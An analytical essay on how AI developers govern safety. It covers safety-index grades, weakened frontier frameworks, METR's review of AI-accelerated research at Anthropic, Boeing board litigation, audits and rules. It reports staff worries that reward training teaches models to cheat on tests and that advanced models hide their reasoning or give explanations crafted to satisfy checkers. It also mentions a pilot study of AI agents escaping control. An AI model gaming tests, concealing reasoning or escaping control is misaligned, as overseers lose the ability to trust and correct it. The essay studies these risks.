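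A company can evidently give up an important safety commitment and still get a better grade from the Index. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally if its models became too dangerous, and explained why at length. One of the Index's reviewers thought this had undermined safety frameworks across the industry, yet Anthropic's grade for its framework rose from C+ to B- between the two editions. The new version of the framework promised more outside review and may be better overall.

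Some indicators measure cooperation with the raters. A company loses credit in the Index if it doesn't answer the Index's survey or endorse a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it would be safe. In 2026 xAI didn't answer the survey for the first time, which probably explains part of its fall.

These indicators belong to an area called information sharing. Averaging only the other five grades still puts Anthropic first, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind close together, then Meta, then xAI. The ranking therefore doesn't depend on the credit companies get for answering questionnaires. The other five areas still rely on company documents, though less heavily.

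### Rules that change when they start to matter

A written rule matters most when it stops a company from doing something it wants to do. Since early 2025, all five companies have weakened their rules or begun to rewrite them, sometimes just as a model was approaching a limit.

xAI is the clearest case. Its draft framework of February 2025 set specific limits on dangerous capabilities. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's limits for cyberattacks, and the final framework removed those limits the following month. xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card, the report on a model's abilities and test results, although its framework promised to share such results. A company that never published a draft would have looked more consistent.

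OpenAI had a similar problem in August 2026 and handled it more openly. It slowed the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level of its safety framework (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). It announced at the same time that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023. Two weeks later it said that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and that it would release the model broadly but limit its strongest cyberattack abilities to trusted testers (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)). The older rules called for a halt to development at that level until safeguards were ready. Restricting access may have been a sensible safeguard, but it is hard to hold a company to a framework that the company is rewriting.

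Google DeepMind's 2025 revision lets the company justify releasing a model partly on the grounds that it adds little risk beyond what competitors' models already pose. The Index found that Meta had also backed away from its promise to pause. If each developer measures itself against the others, they can all lower their standards together without any of them breaking a rule.

The companies with better-rated governance have therefore not kept their promises noticeably longer, though they have explained the changes better. Anthropic published its reasons and OpenAI announced its rewrite in advance, while SaferAI found no clear justification for the changes at xAI and Google DeepMind.

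### Incidents depend on the product

Incidents provide evidence that doesn't rely on a company's own account, but they also depend on what the company sells and to whom. The Index's reviewers gave xAI a failing grade for current harms, citing reports that its Grok chatbot had mass-produced sexual images of children. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over suicides that they blame on chatbots. A jury returned a $375 million verdict against Meta over child safety.

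Anthropic got the best grade, a B-, but it sells mainly to businesses, so fewer lonely teenagers use its models. Reviewers criticised its work for the military, including a reported link to a strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Iran. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he didn't know how the armed forces had used the system.

Incident counts would be more informative if researchers could divide them by users or hours of use, as workplace safety researchers do with injuries per worker. No developer seems to publish enough data for this. xAI's record is still hard to excuse by its size, because OpenAI and Google have far more users and have had no comparable scandal over images of children.

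### What METR found inside Anthropic

Outside checks come closest to measuring what companies do. METR has done the most thorough ones, and its main finding is about the company with the best ratings.

Anthropic regularly publishes reports on the risks of its models, including the risk that AI will speed up AI research so much that safety work can't keep pace. In its August 2026 report, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed (Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026)).

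METR then spent about 11 weeks analysing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (range 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and thought that AI's help explained most of the speed-up. METR also compared the public August report with a private version and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

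This doesn't prove that Anthropic's statement in August was false. The company estimated how much AI helped, while METR measured how much faster models were improving for any reason. If AI caused most but not all of a 1.9-fold speed-up, AI alone had not quite doubled the pace. But even an accurate statement could have left readers with too low an estimate of the overall speed-up.

In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR had already warned Anthropic that the argument in the company's February report overlooked the chance of a large speed-up before AI could do the research entirely by itself, which is roughly what METR found in November. Two reports that leaned the same way are weak evidence of wishful thinking, and the cause may instead be honest difficulty with a new kind of measurement. METR's own evidence included informal polls in which staff said that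 the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, though this figure shouldn't be taken literally.

McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He defended Anthropic's decision to redact much of the evidence, saying it was commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it accepts access and free use of models from the companies it studies.

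The finding counts against Anthropic's report, but it exists only because Anthropic let METR in. The company's own disclosures count against it in the same way. Its August report revealed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that screen for dangerous uses, which the company had not noticed at the time (ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026)). In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) calls some of the new information alarming but thinks better of the company for volunteering it. A developer that publishes nothing could have the same gap without outsiders learning of it.

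Four of the five companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have accepted at least one check by METR. In early 2026 they took part in a pilot study of whether AI agents could escape control inside the companies that build them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the study and does not name xAI as a participant.

### The same doubts at two different companies

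On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that many employees at both Anthropic and OpenAI doubt that their strongest internal models can be safely released. It cited more than two dozen people, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Their two main worries were that rewarding a model during training for passing tests can teach it to cheat on them, and that the most advanced models increasingly hide their reasoning or give explanations designed to satisfy the people checking it. Some staff thought these problems were fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models.

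Some employees also feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and thought these executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models*. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* points out that the article didn't name these employees or include the executives' answer to that charge. Anthropic did tell Axios that it might hold models back even when this cost it money, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

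Two dozen people is a lot for a news story, but they are a tiny fraction of the staff at two companies with thousands of employees. Worried staff are also more likely to talk to a reporter. The report is therefore good evidence that these doubts exist but weak evidence of how common they are. An anonymous survey asking the same questions at all five companies would provide far better evidence.

Even so, the doubts at the two companies are strikingly similar. Anthropic has a founder in charge of much of its safety work and the best-rated governance in the industry, while OpenAI has reorganised its safety staff repeatedly. If structure made a large difference to whether a company could control its best models, Anthropic's staff would probably be noticeably calmer. The simplest explanation is that both companies face a scientific problem that neither can solve yet. Axios wrote about only these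 two companies, so we can't tell from its report whether staff at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are happier.

### Is structure the cause?

Five companies are too few to separate the possible causes of differences in safety work. Anthropic differs from xAI in its rules, but also in its founders' beliefs, its customers and the people who apply to work there. Any of these could explain why Anthropic publishes dozens of safety papers and xAI publishes none.

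Wealth doesn't explain the companies' scores on written governance. Google and Meta made large profits from advertising long before Anthropic had any revenue, yet both score lower than Anthropic. Long experience of running a large company doesn't explain the scores either, because Microsoft and Amazon also score below Anthropic and OpenAI in the framework study.

Founders' beliefs are much harder to rule out as an explanation. People who think AI could be catastrophic are more likely to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer and to fund safety research, so companies with an officer would tend to do more of this research even if the officer made no difference. If xAI copied Anthropic's whole policy but Musk didn't want the work done, the policy could achieve very little.

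Safety-minded staff also choose where they work. Suppose two companies each have 100 equally good safety researchers, and 20 move from one to the other because they prefer its leaders. The second company now has 50% more safety researchers and will probably publish more, although its structure has not improved anyone's work. This selection effect makes the gap between the companies look like an achievement of management, even though the industry as a whole does no more safety work than before.

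Following one company over time avoids some of these problems, because its founders and products change more slowly than its rules. xAI's grade fell after SpaceX bought it, but xAI also stopped answering the survey. Meta's grade rose after it published a more detailed framework, partly because the framework counted towards the grade. These changes therefore provide little evidence about the safety of either company's models.

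xAI's position at the bottom of the five survives these objections best. Its low grade in the Index agrees with the missing model card, the limits it removed after a model had passed them, the images of children and its absence from METR's pilot. These come from different kinds of evidence and can't all be products of poor paperwork. They show that xAI does less safety work in public view, and probably less altogether, though Musk's priorities are at least as good an explanation as the lack of formal roles.

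Companies also seem to differ in how open they are to outsiders. METR got unusually deep access to Anthropic's data, and OpenAI has let assessors work on site. Documents can't substitute for this access, which lets outsiders correct a company's mistakes, as METR did in November. This openness may owe more to leaders' choices than to structure, since neither company's reporting lines required it to let anyone in.

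The evidence for a gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is much weaker. They differ by one percentage point in the framework study's overall score, and which of them looks more cautious has changed from month to month. In August 2026, OpenAI looked more cautious, the reverse of the study's ranking. It slowed its new model, while Anthropic said it had no need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own report. Within weeks, Amodei was asking the whole industry to slow down, and Anthropic later postponed training a new model to strengthen its security.

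## Can boards, auditors and regulators make a company manage safety better?

Outsiders can usually get a company to create safety committees, reporting channels and reviews. They have much more difficulty getting managers to act on the findings, and nobody has yet measured whether outside pressure makes an AI company's models safer. Boeing is the most instructive case. Its shareholders won major reforms of its board, and less than two years later a door plug blew out of one of its planes.

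### The duty to monitor

Directors choose a company's chief executive, decide which reports they want to see and can refuse to approve plans, but they don't run the company. Many large US companies, including OpenAI, are incorporated in Delaware, so that state's courts largely decide what duties directors owe the company.

Since the Caremark case of 1996, Delaware's courts have expected directors to make an honest effort to set up a system that warns them of lawbreaking, and then to pay attention to it. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products killed three people. K&L Gates' *Approval of US$237.5 Million Settlement in Boeing Derivative Action* (2022) explains that the state's Supreme Court expected more of directors where a product is "mission critical" and the industry is heavily regulated. Directors of a food company are therefore expected to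 oversee food safety especially closely.

Shareholders who sue directors over this duty rarely win. The claim belongs to the company, so shareholders first have to show that most of the directors couldn't judge it fairly, usually because those directors would probably be liable themselves. They need detailed facts from the start. They also have to show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty, so even gross carelessness isn't enough.

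### Boeing's shareholders sue twice

Boeing's shareholders got past these obstacles after the two 737 MAX crashes. Their complaint alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and that the audit committee, which handled risk in general, never mentioned "safety" in connection with the 737 MAX from its development until its grounding in 2019. Judge Morgan Zurn called such claims "extremely difficult" to bring but let this one proceed (*In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, 2021). The lawyers Weinstein, Epstein and Lucas described the decision in *Boeing* (2021) as one of a series of such rulings in recent years, so the odds of a claim going ahead may have improved a little.

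The two sides settled for $237.5 million. ISS, a firm that advises shareholders, pointed out that the directors' insurers paid the money and that it went to Boeing. The settlement recovered roughly 1% of the $22.5 billion or so that, by K&L Gates' figures, the crashes had cost the company. Because the directors paid nothing themselves, the settlement gave them little financial reason to behave differently next time.

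The reforms probably mattered more than the money. Boeing created a board committee for aerospace safety and a safety organisation that reports to it. It also separated the jobs of chair and chief executive, and promised to have at least three directors with relevant expertise. Afterwards the board discussed aircraft safety at every meeting, and the new committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024.

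The door plug came off in the middle of that period, in January 2024, and shareholders sued again. Zurn dismissed the case in August 2026 in a second ruling, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (2026). The shareholders had described, over 95 pages, warnings that had reached the directors, but Zurn found that these were at most "yellow flags". Many concerned general problems such as inexperienced staff, and others had nothing to do with door plugs.

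One of the warnings shows how little a report can achieve. Boeing's factory staff sometimes certified steps they hadn't done properly. According to a 2023 report to directors, the problem had stayed "steady" since 2021 and efforts to fix it had not yet produced meaningful improvement. Zurn took this as evidence that managers were working on it. A director with factory experience might have asked why two years of work had brought so little improvement. The directors also knew that the aviation regulator had sent Boeing formal notices, but the shareholders couldn't show that the directors knew any of these concerned missing records of removed parts, the problem that led to the door plug losing its bolts.

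The court only asked whether the directors had acted in bad faith, so its ruling doesn't mean that the board oversaw safety well. One blowout doesn't prove that the reforms failed either, since nobody knows how many other faults they prevented. The committee met within a day of the accident, and some members inspected the factory within two weeks. The reforms clearly changed what the board discussed, but there is much less evidence that they changed how people worked in the factory.

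Directors of AI companies face even less risk of being held liable than Boeing's did. Delaware's courts distinguish legal risk, where a company might break a rule, from business risk, where they presume that directors acted in good faith. Aircraft makers work under detailed safety regulations, but few laws specify how an AI company must test a model, so a court would probably treat a decision to shorten the tests as a business judgement. If a statute required those tests, the same decision could count as a legal risk, and shareholders who sued would have a better chance of winning. New rules could therefore put pressure on directors even if the regulator never fined anyone.

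### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, which the company said in September 2024 could delay a launch until safety concerns had been dealt with. Under terms OpenAI agreed with California's attorney general in October 2025, the committee can also demand extra safeguards or halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own thresholds. The committee belongs to the non-profit OpenAI Foundation. Kolter doesn't sit on the board of the business but can attend its meetings.

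On paper this is a strong power, stronger than any that Boeing's safety committee is known to have. It is hard to tell whether it works, partly because Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press, soon after the 2025 agreement, whether the committee had ever halted a release. Even an unused veto can work if executives fix problems because they expect the committee to block a release.

The committee's main weakness is that it has to rely on what executives and staff tell it, as OpenAI's directors had to in the dispute over GPT-4's reviews. Its power to halt a release also doesn't get a safety team more chips in the months before the release.

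### What auditors would examine

Auditors could give directors a second source of information. Miles Brundage, who used to lead OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, now works on setting up such audits. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors examine the whole company instead of testing one model at a time. They worry that an auditor might correctly find the main public model safe and never learn of a riskier one that staff use internally.

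Their auditors would examine a company's models, its chips and how it allocates them, and how it makes decisions. To study decisions, they would read release checklists, minutes and logs of complaints that staff had taken to senior managers. They would also interview people in safety, security, policy and product teams, partly to find out whether colleagues cut corners. An auditor could have settled the argument over compute for OpenAI's Superalignment team in a few days by comparing the compute records with the budget.

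How much an audit finds depends on its depth. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels and stress that their cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Length | Rough cost | What it could reveal about management |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Obvious gaps in the written policies |
| 2 | Several months | $1 million or more | Sloppy work, and rules that staff don't follow |
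| 3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment |
| 4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, even by a determined company |

Brundage and colleagues want every frontier developer to have at least a level 1 audit, and the most advanced ones to reach level 2 soon. A level 1 auditor mostly relies on the company's own account of how it works, so an auditor would need level 2 to be able to tell whether a bureaucracy works in practice or exists only on paper. Levels 3 and 4 still need technical research.

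AI companies can easily afford audits, but qualified auditors are scarce. An audit team needs experts in AI, security, biological weapons and corporate governance, and many of the people who know AI best own shares in the companies they would audit. Brundage and colleagues would bar anyone who owns shares in a company from leading its audit. They suggest training academics and setting up an accreditation scheme.

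There are also very few clients. Financial auditors commonly hold that no more than 10% or 15% of their fees should come from one client. A firm that audited only six AI companies, for equal fees, would get about 17% from each. It couldn't easily afford to lose any of them, which would give it a reason to soften its criticism.

The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed this for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some readings checked again. Auditors became about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less. The experiment suggests that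 who picks and pays the auditor matters a great deal, although emissions are easier to measure than a company's safety culture. Brundage and colleagues want AI developers to move away from paying their own auditors directly.

### What the rules require

Three sets of rules now affect how AI companies organise their safety work, but none specifies how many people or chips a company must use.

| Rules | What they ask of internal organisation | If a company doesn't comply |
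|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | Assign responsibility for severe risks at every level. Give those people enough staff, money, information and compute. Promote a healthy risk culture. | The EU's AI Office can seek fines under the AI Act of up to 3% of worldwide turnover |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Publish a safety framework that covers governance and internal use of models. Give staff an anonymous reporting channel, and tell directors every quarter what came through it. | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
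| White House accord (September 2026) | Set up internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. | No legal penalty |

The EU code comes closest to addressing resources, because it lists compute among the things that safety staff need. The company first judges whether it has provided enough, and the AI Office can dispute that judgment later. Signing the code is voluntary, since a company can show in other ways that it complies with the AI Act, and Meta refused to sign in 2025.

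SB 53 mostly holds companies to their own promises, so a company could protect itself by promising less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps, including a pause in development, which makes those commitments hard to break. Seven of the 12 frameworks gave internal auditors no role. The fines are also small. At its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would earn $1 million in about eight minutes. The quarterly report to directors may have more effect, because a director who has read a complaint can't later claim not to have known about it.

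Under the White House accord, the board committee hears from both the internal team and the outside auditor, and must make sure that managers fix the problems those two find. This sensible design resembles the three lines of defence that banks use. But Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the approach as corporate "self-policing". President Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no government-appointed auditor and no agreed method of testing.

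On 3 December 2026 the White House published the first deadlines for the six signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will "aim" to have its board committee meet by then to review compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

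If a company hires auditors at the deadline, these dates leave them at most a few weeks. That is barely enough time for a level 1 audit and too little for a level 2 audit, so most directors will probably review compliance in January using the company's own account. Six companies will also be looking for auditors from a small pool in the same month. An early meeting is still useful if directors use it to decide what they want the auditors to find out.

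It is too early to have evidence that any of these rules has made a model safer. If the result of the trial in Bangladeshi factories also holds for AI companies, the rules will help most at companies that are already well managed.

### One page of questions for a director

A director who spends a few days a month on a company can't read everything. Boeing's directors received a lot of material, and the important part was easy to miss. Directors may do better to ask the same few questions every quarter and insist on a numerical answer to each.

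The table applies eight questions to Larkfield, an invented AI developer with 2,000 staff.

| Question | Larkfield's answer | How to improve the number without improving safety |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the compute promised to safety teams did they get? | 60% | Count the compute used to monitor customers |
| How many days pass between a written safety objection and a written decision? | Usually 3, but one objection has been open for 60 | Leave out objections that are still open |
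| How many models went into use without a required review? | 3 of 14, two of them internal | Leave out internal models, or call a new model an "update" |
| How many days did testers have with the final version? | 9, against 21 planned | Start counting when they get an early version |
| How many approved safety posts have someone in them? | 29 of 40 | Cancel the 11 vacancies |
| How long have safety leaders held their current posts? | 7 months (median) | Keep the titles and move the work elsewhere |
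| How many exceptions to the launch rules has nobody reviewed for six months? | 11 | Renew all of them in one meeting |
| Do launch dates cut testing short? | 10% of executives and 65% of testers say yes | Let managers see who gave which answer |

Larkfield's compute figure is the easiest to inflate. Suppose the company promised its safety teams 10,000 chips but gave them 6,000, and used another 8,000 to monitor customers' use of its models. An executive could count both and report 14,000 chips, or 140% of the promise, even though the safety teams were 4,000 chips short.

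Averages can hide the worst cases. Suppose staff raised ten objections, and nine were decided after three days but the tenth is still open after 60. The average wait is three days if only the closed objections count and 8.7 days if the open one is included. The median is three days either way. A director should ask for the longest wait and what that objection was about, since managers are likely to settle the easy ones first.

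The number of skipped reviews depends on what counts as a model. If six of Larkfield's 14 models are internal, including two of the three that weren't reviewed, leaving out the internal models changes the figure from three in 14 to one in eight. Relabelling the remaining unreviewed model as an update then changes it to none in seven, even though no more reviews have been done.

Tenure is the hardest number to interpret. Seven months is short, but a head of safety who has stayed for six years might be excellent or might never object to anything. To find out which, the director would have to ask the leader's staff without the leader in the room.

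It also helps to ask for the same numbers for product teams. If Larkfield's product teams got 97% of their promised compute and have filled nearly all their posts, the shortfall in safety looks like a choice, and the director should ask who made it. If product teams also got only 60%, bad planning is the more likely problem.

Executives will learn to game any number that directors watch. Brundage and colleagues raise the same problem for audits, citing Goodhart's law, which says that once a measure becomes a target, people work on the measure instead of what it was meant to track. Larkfield's directors can make this harder by fixing the definitions a year in advance and not tying bonuses to the numbers. They can also pick one launch at random each quarter and ask for its original records, which would expose most of the tricks in the table.

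The page also matters legally, because a director who reads that three models did not get a legally required review has had a much clearer warning than Boeing's directors got from their general updates. Some company lawyers might therefore prefer that nobody record the number, which would be a good reason for an outside auditor to produce it.

### Does required procedure just produce paperwork?

Many people in technology companies think compulsory procedures would produce a lot of documents and very little safety, and a good deal of evidence supports this view. After the first Boeing ruling, the law firm Weil (2021) reminded boards to oversee safety, but added that documenting the effort might matter even more for litigation. Boeing's board then received many reports, which helped its directors win the second case. In Bangladesh, some factories had records of risk assessments that their safety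 committees had never done.

Paperwork also takes time from the people who understand the danger. If a safety team of 25 spends a fifth of its week on forms, the company loses the equivalent of five full-time researchers. Managers may also feel safer because the forms are complete, and so look less hard for problems that no form covers.

Outsiders can check very little without records. Before they sued, Boeing's shareholders used their legal right to inspect the company's books and obtained more than 640,000 pages. Some of their strongest evidence was that the audit committee's work had not covered safety. Lower injury rates at certified workplaces also suggest that standards can do some good even when they require only procedures.

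The objection is therefore a better argument against bad requirements than against requirements in general. A regulator that asks for a 200-page description of a company's safety culture will get one, probably a polished one. It would learn more by asking when testers received each of the last five models and checking those dates against the computer logs. The company can supply the dates in an afternoon, and it would find it hard to mislead the regulator about them without lying outright.

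Some of the most important work can't be put on such a list. Logs don't show that a researcher had a doubt and decided not to mention it, and a rule can't make an executive curious about why the researcher kept quiet. Directors and auditors can at least talk to the researchers, so the interviews in Brundage and colleagues' proposal may be more useful than the documents. A company that wants less paperwork could start by offering more of these interviews in exchange for fewer forms.
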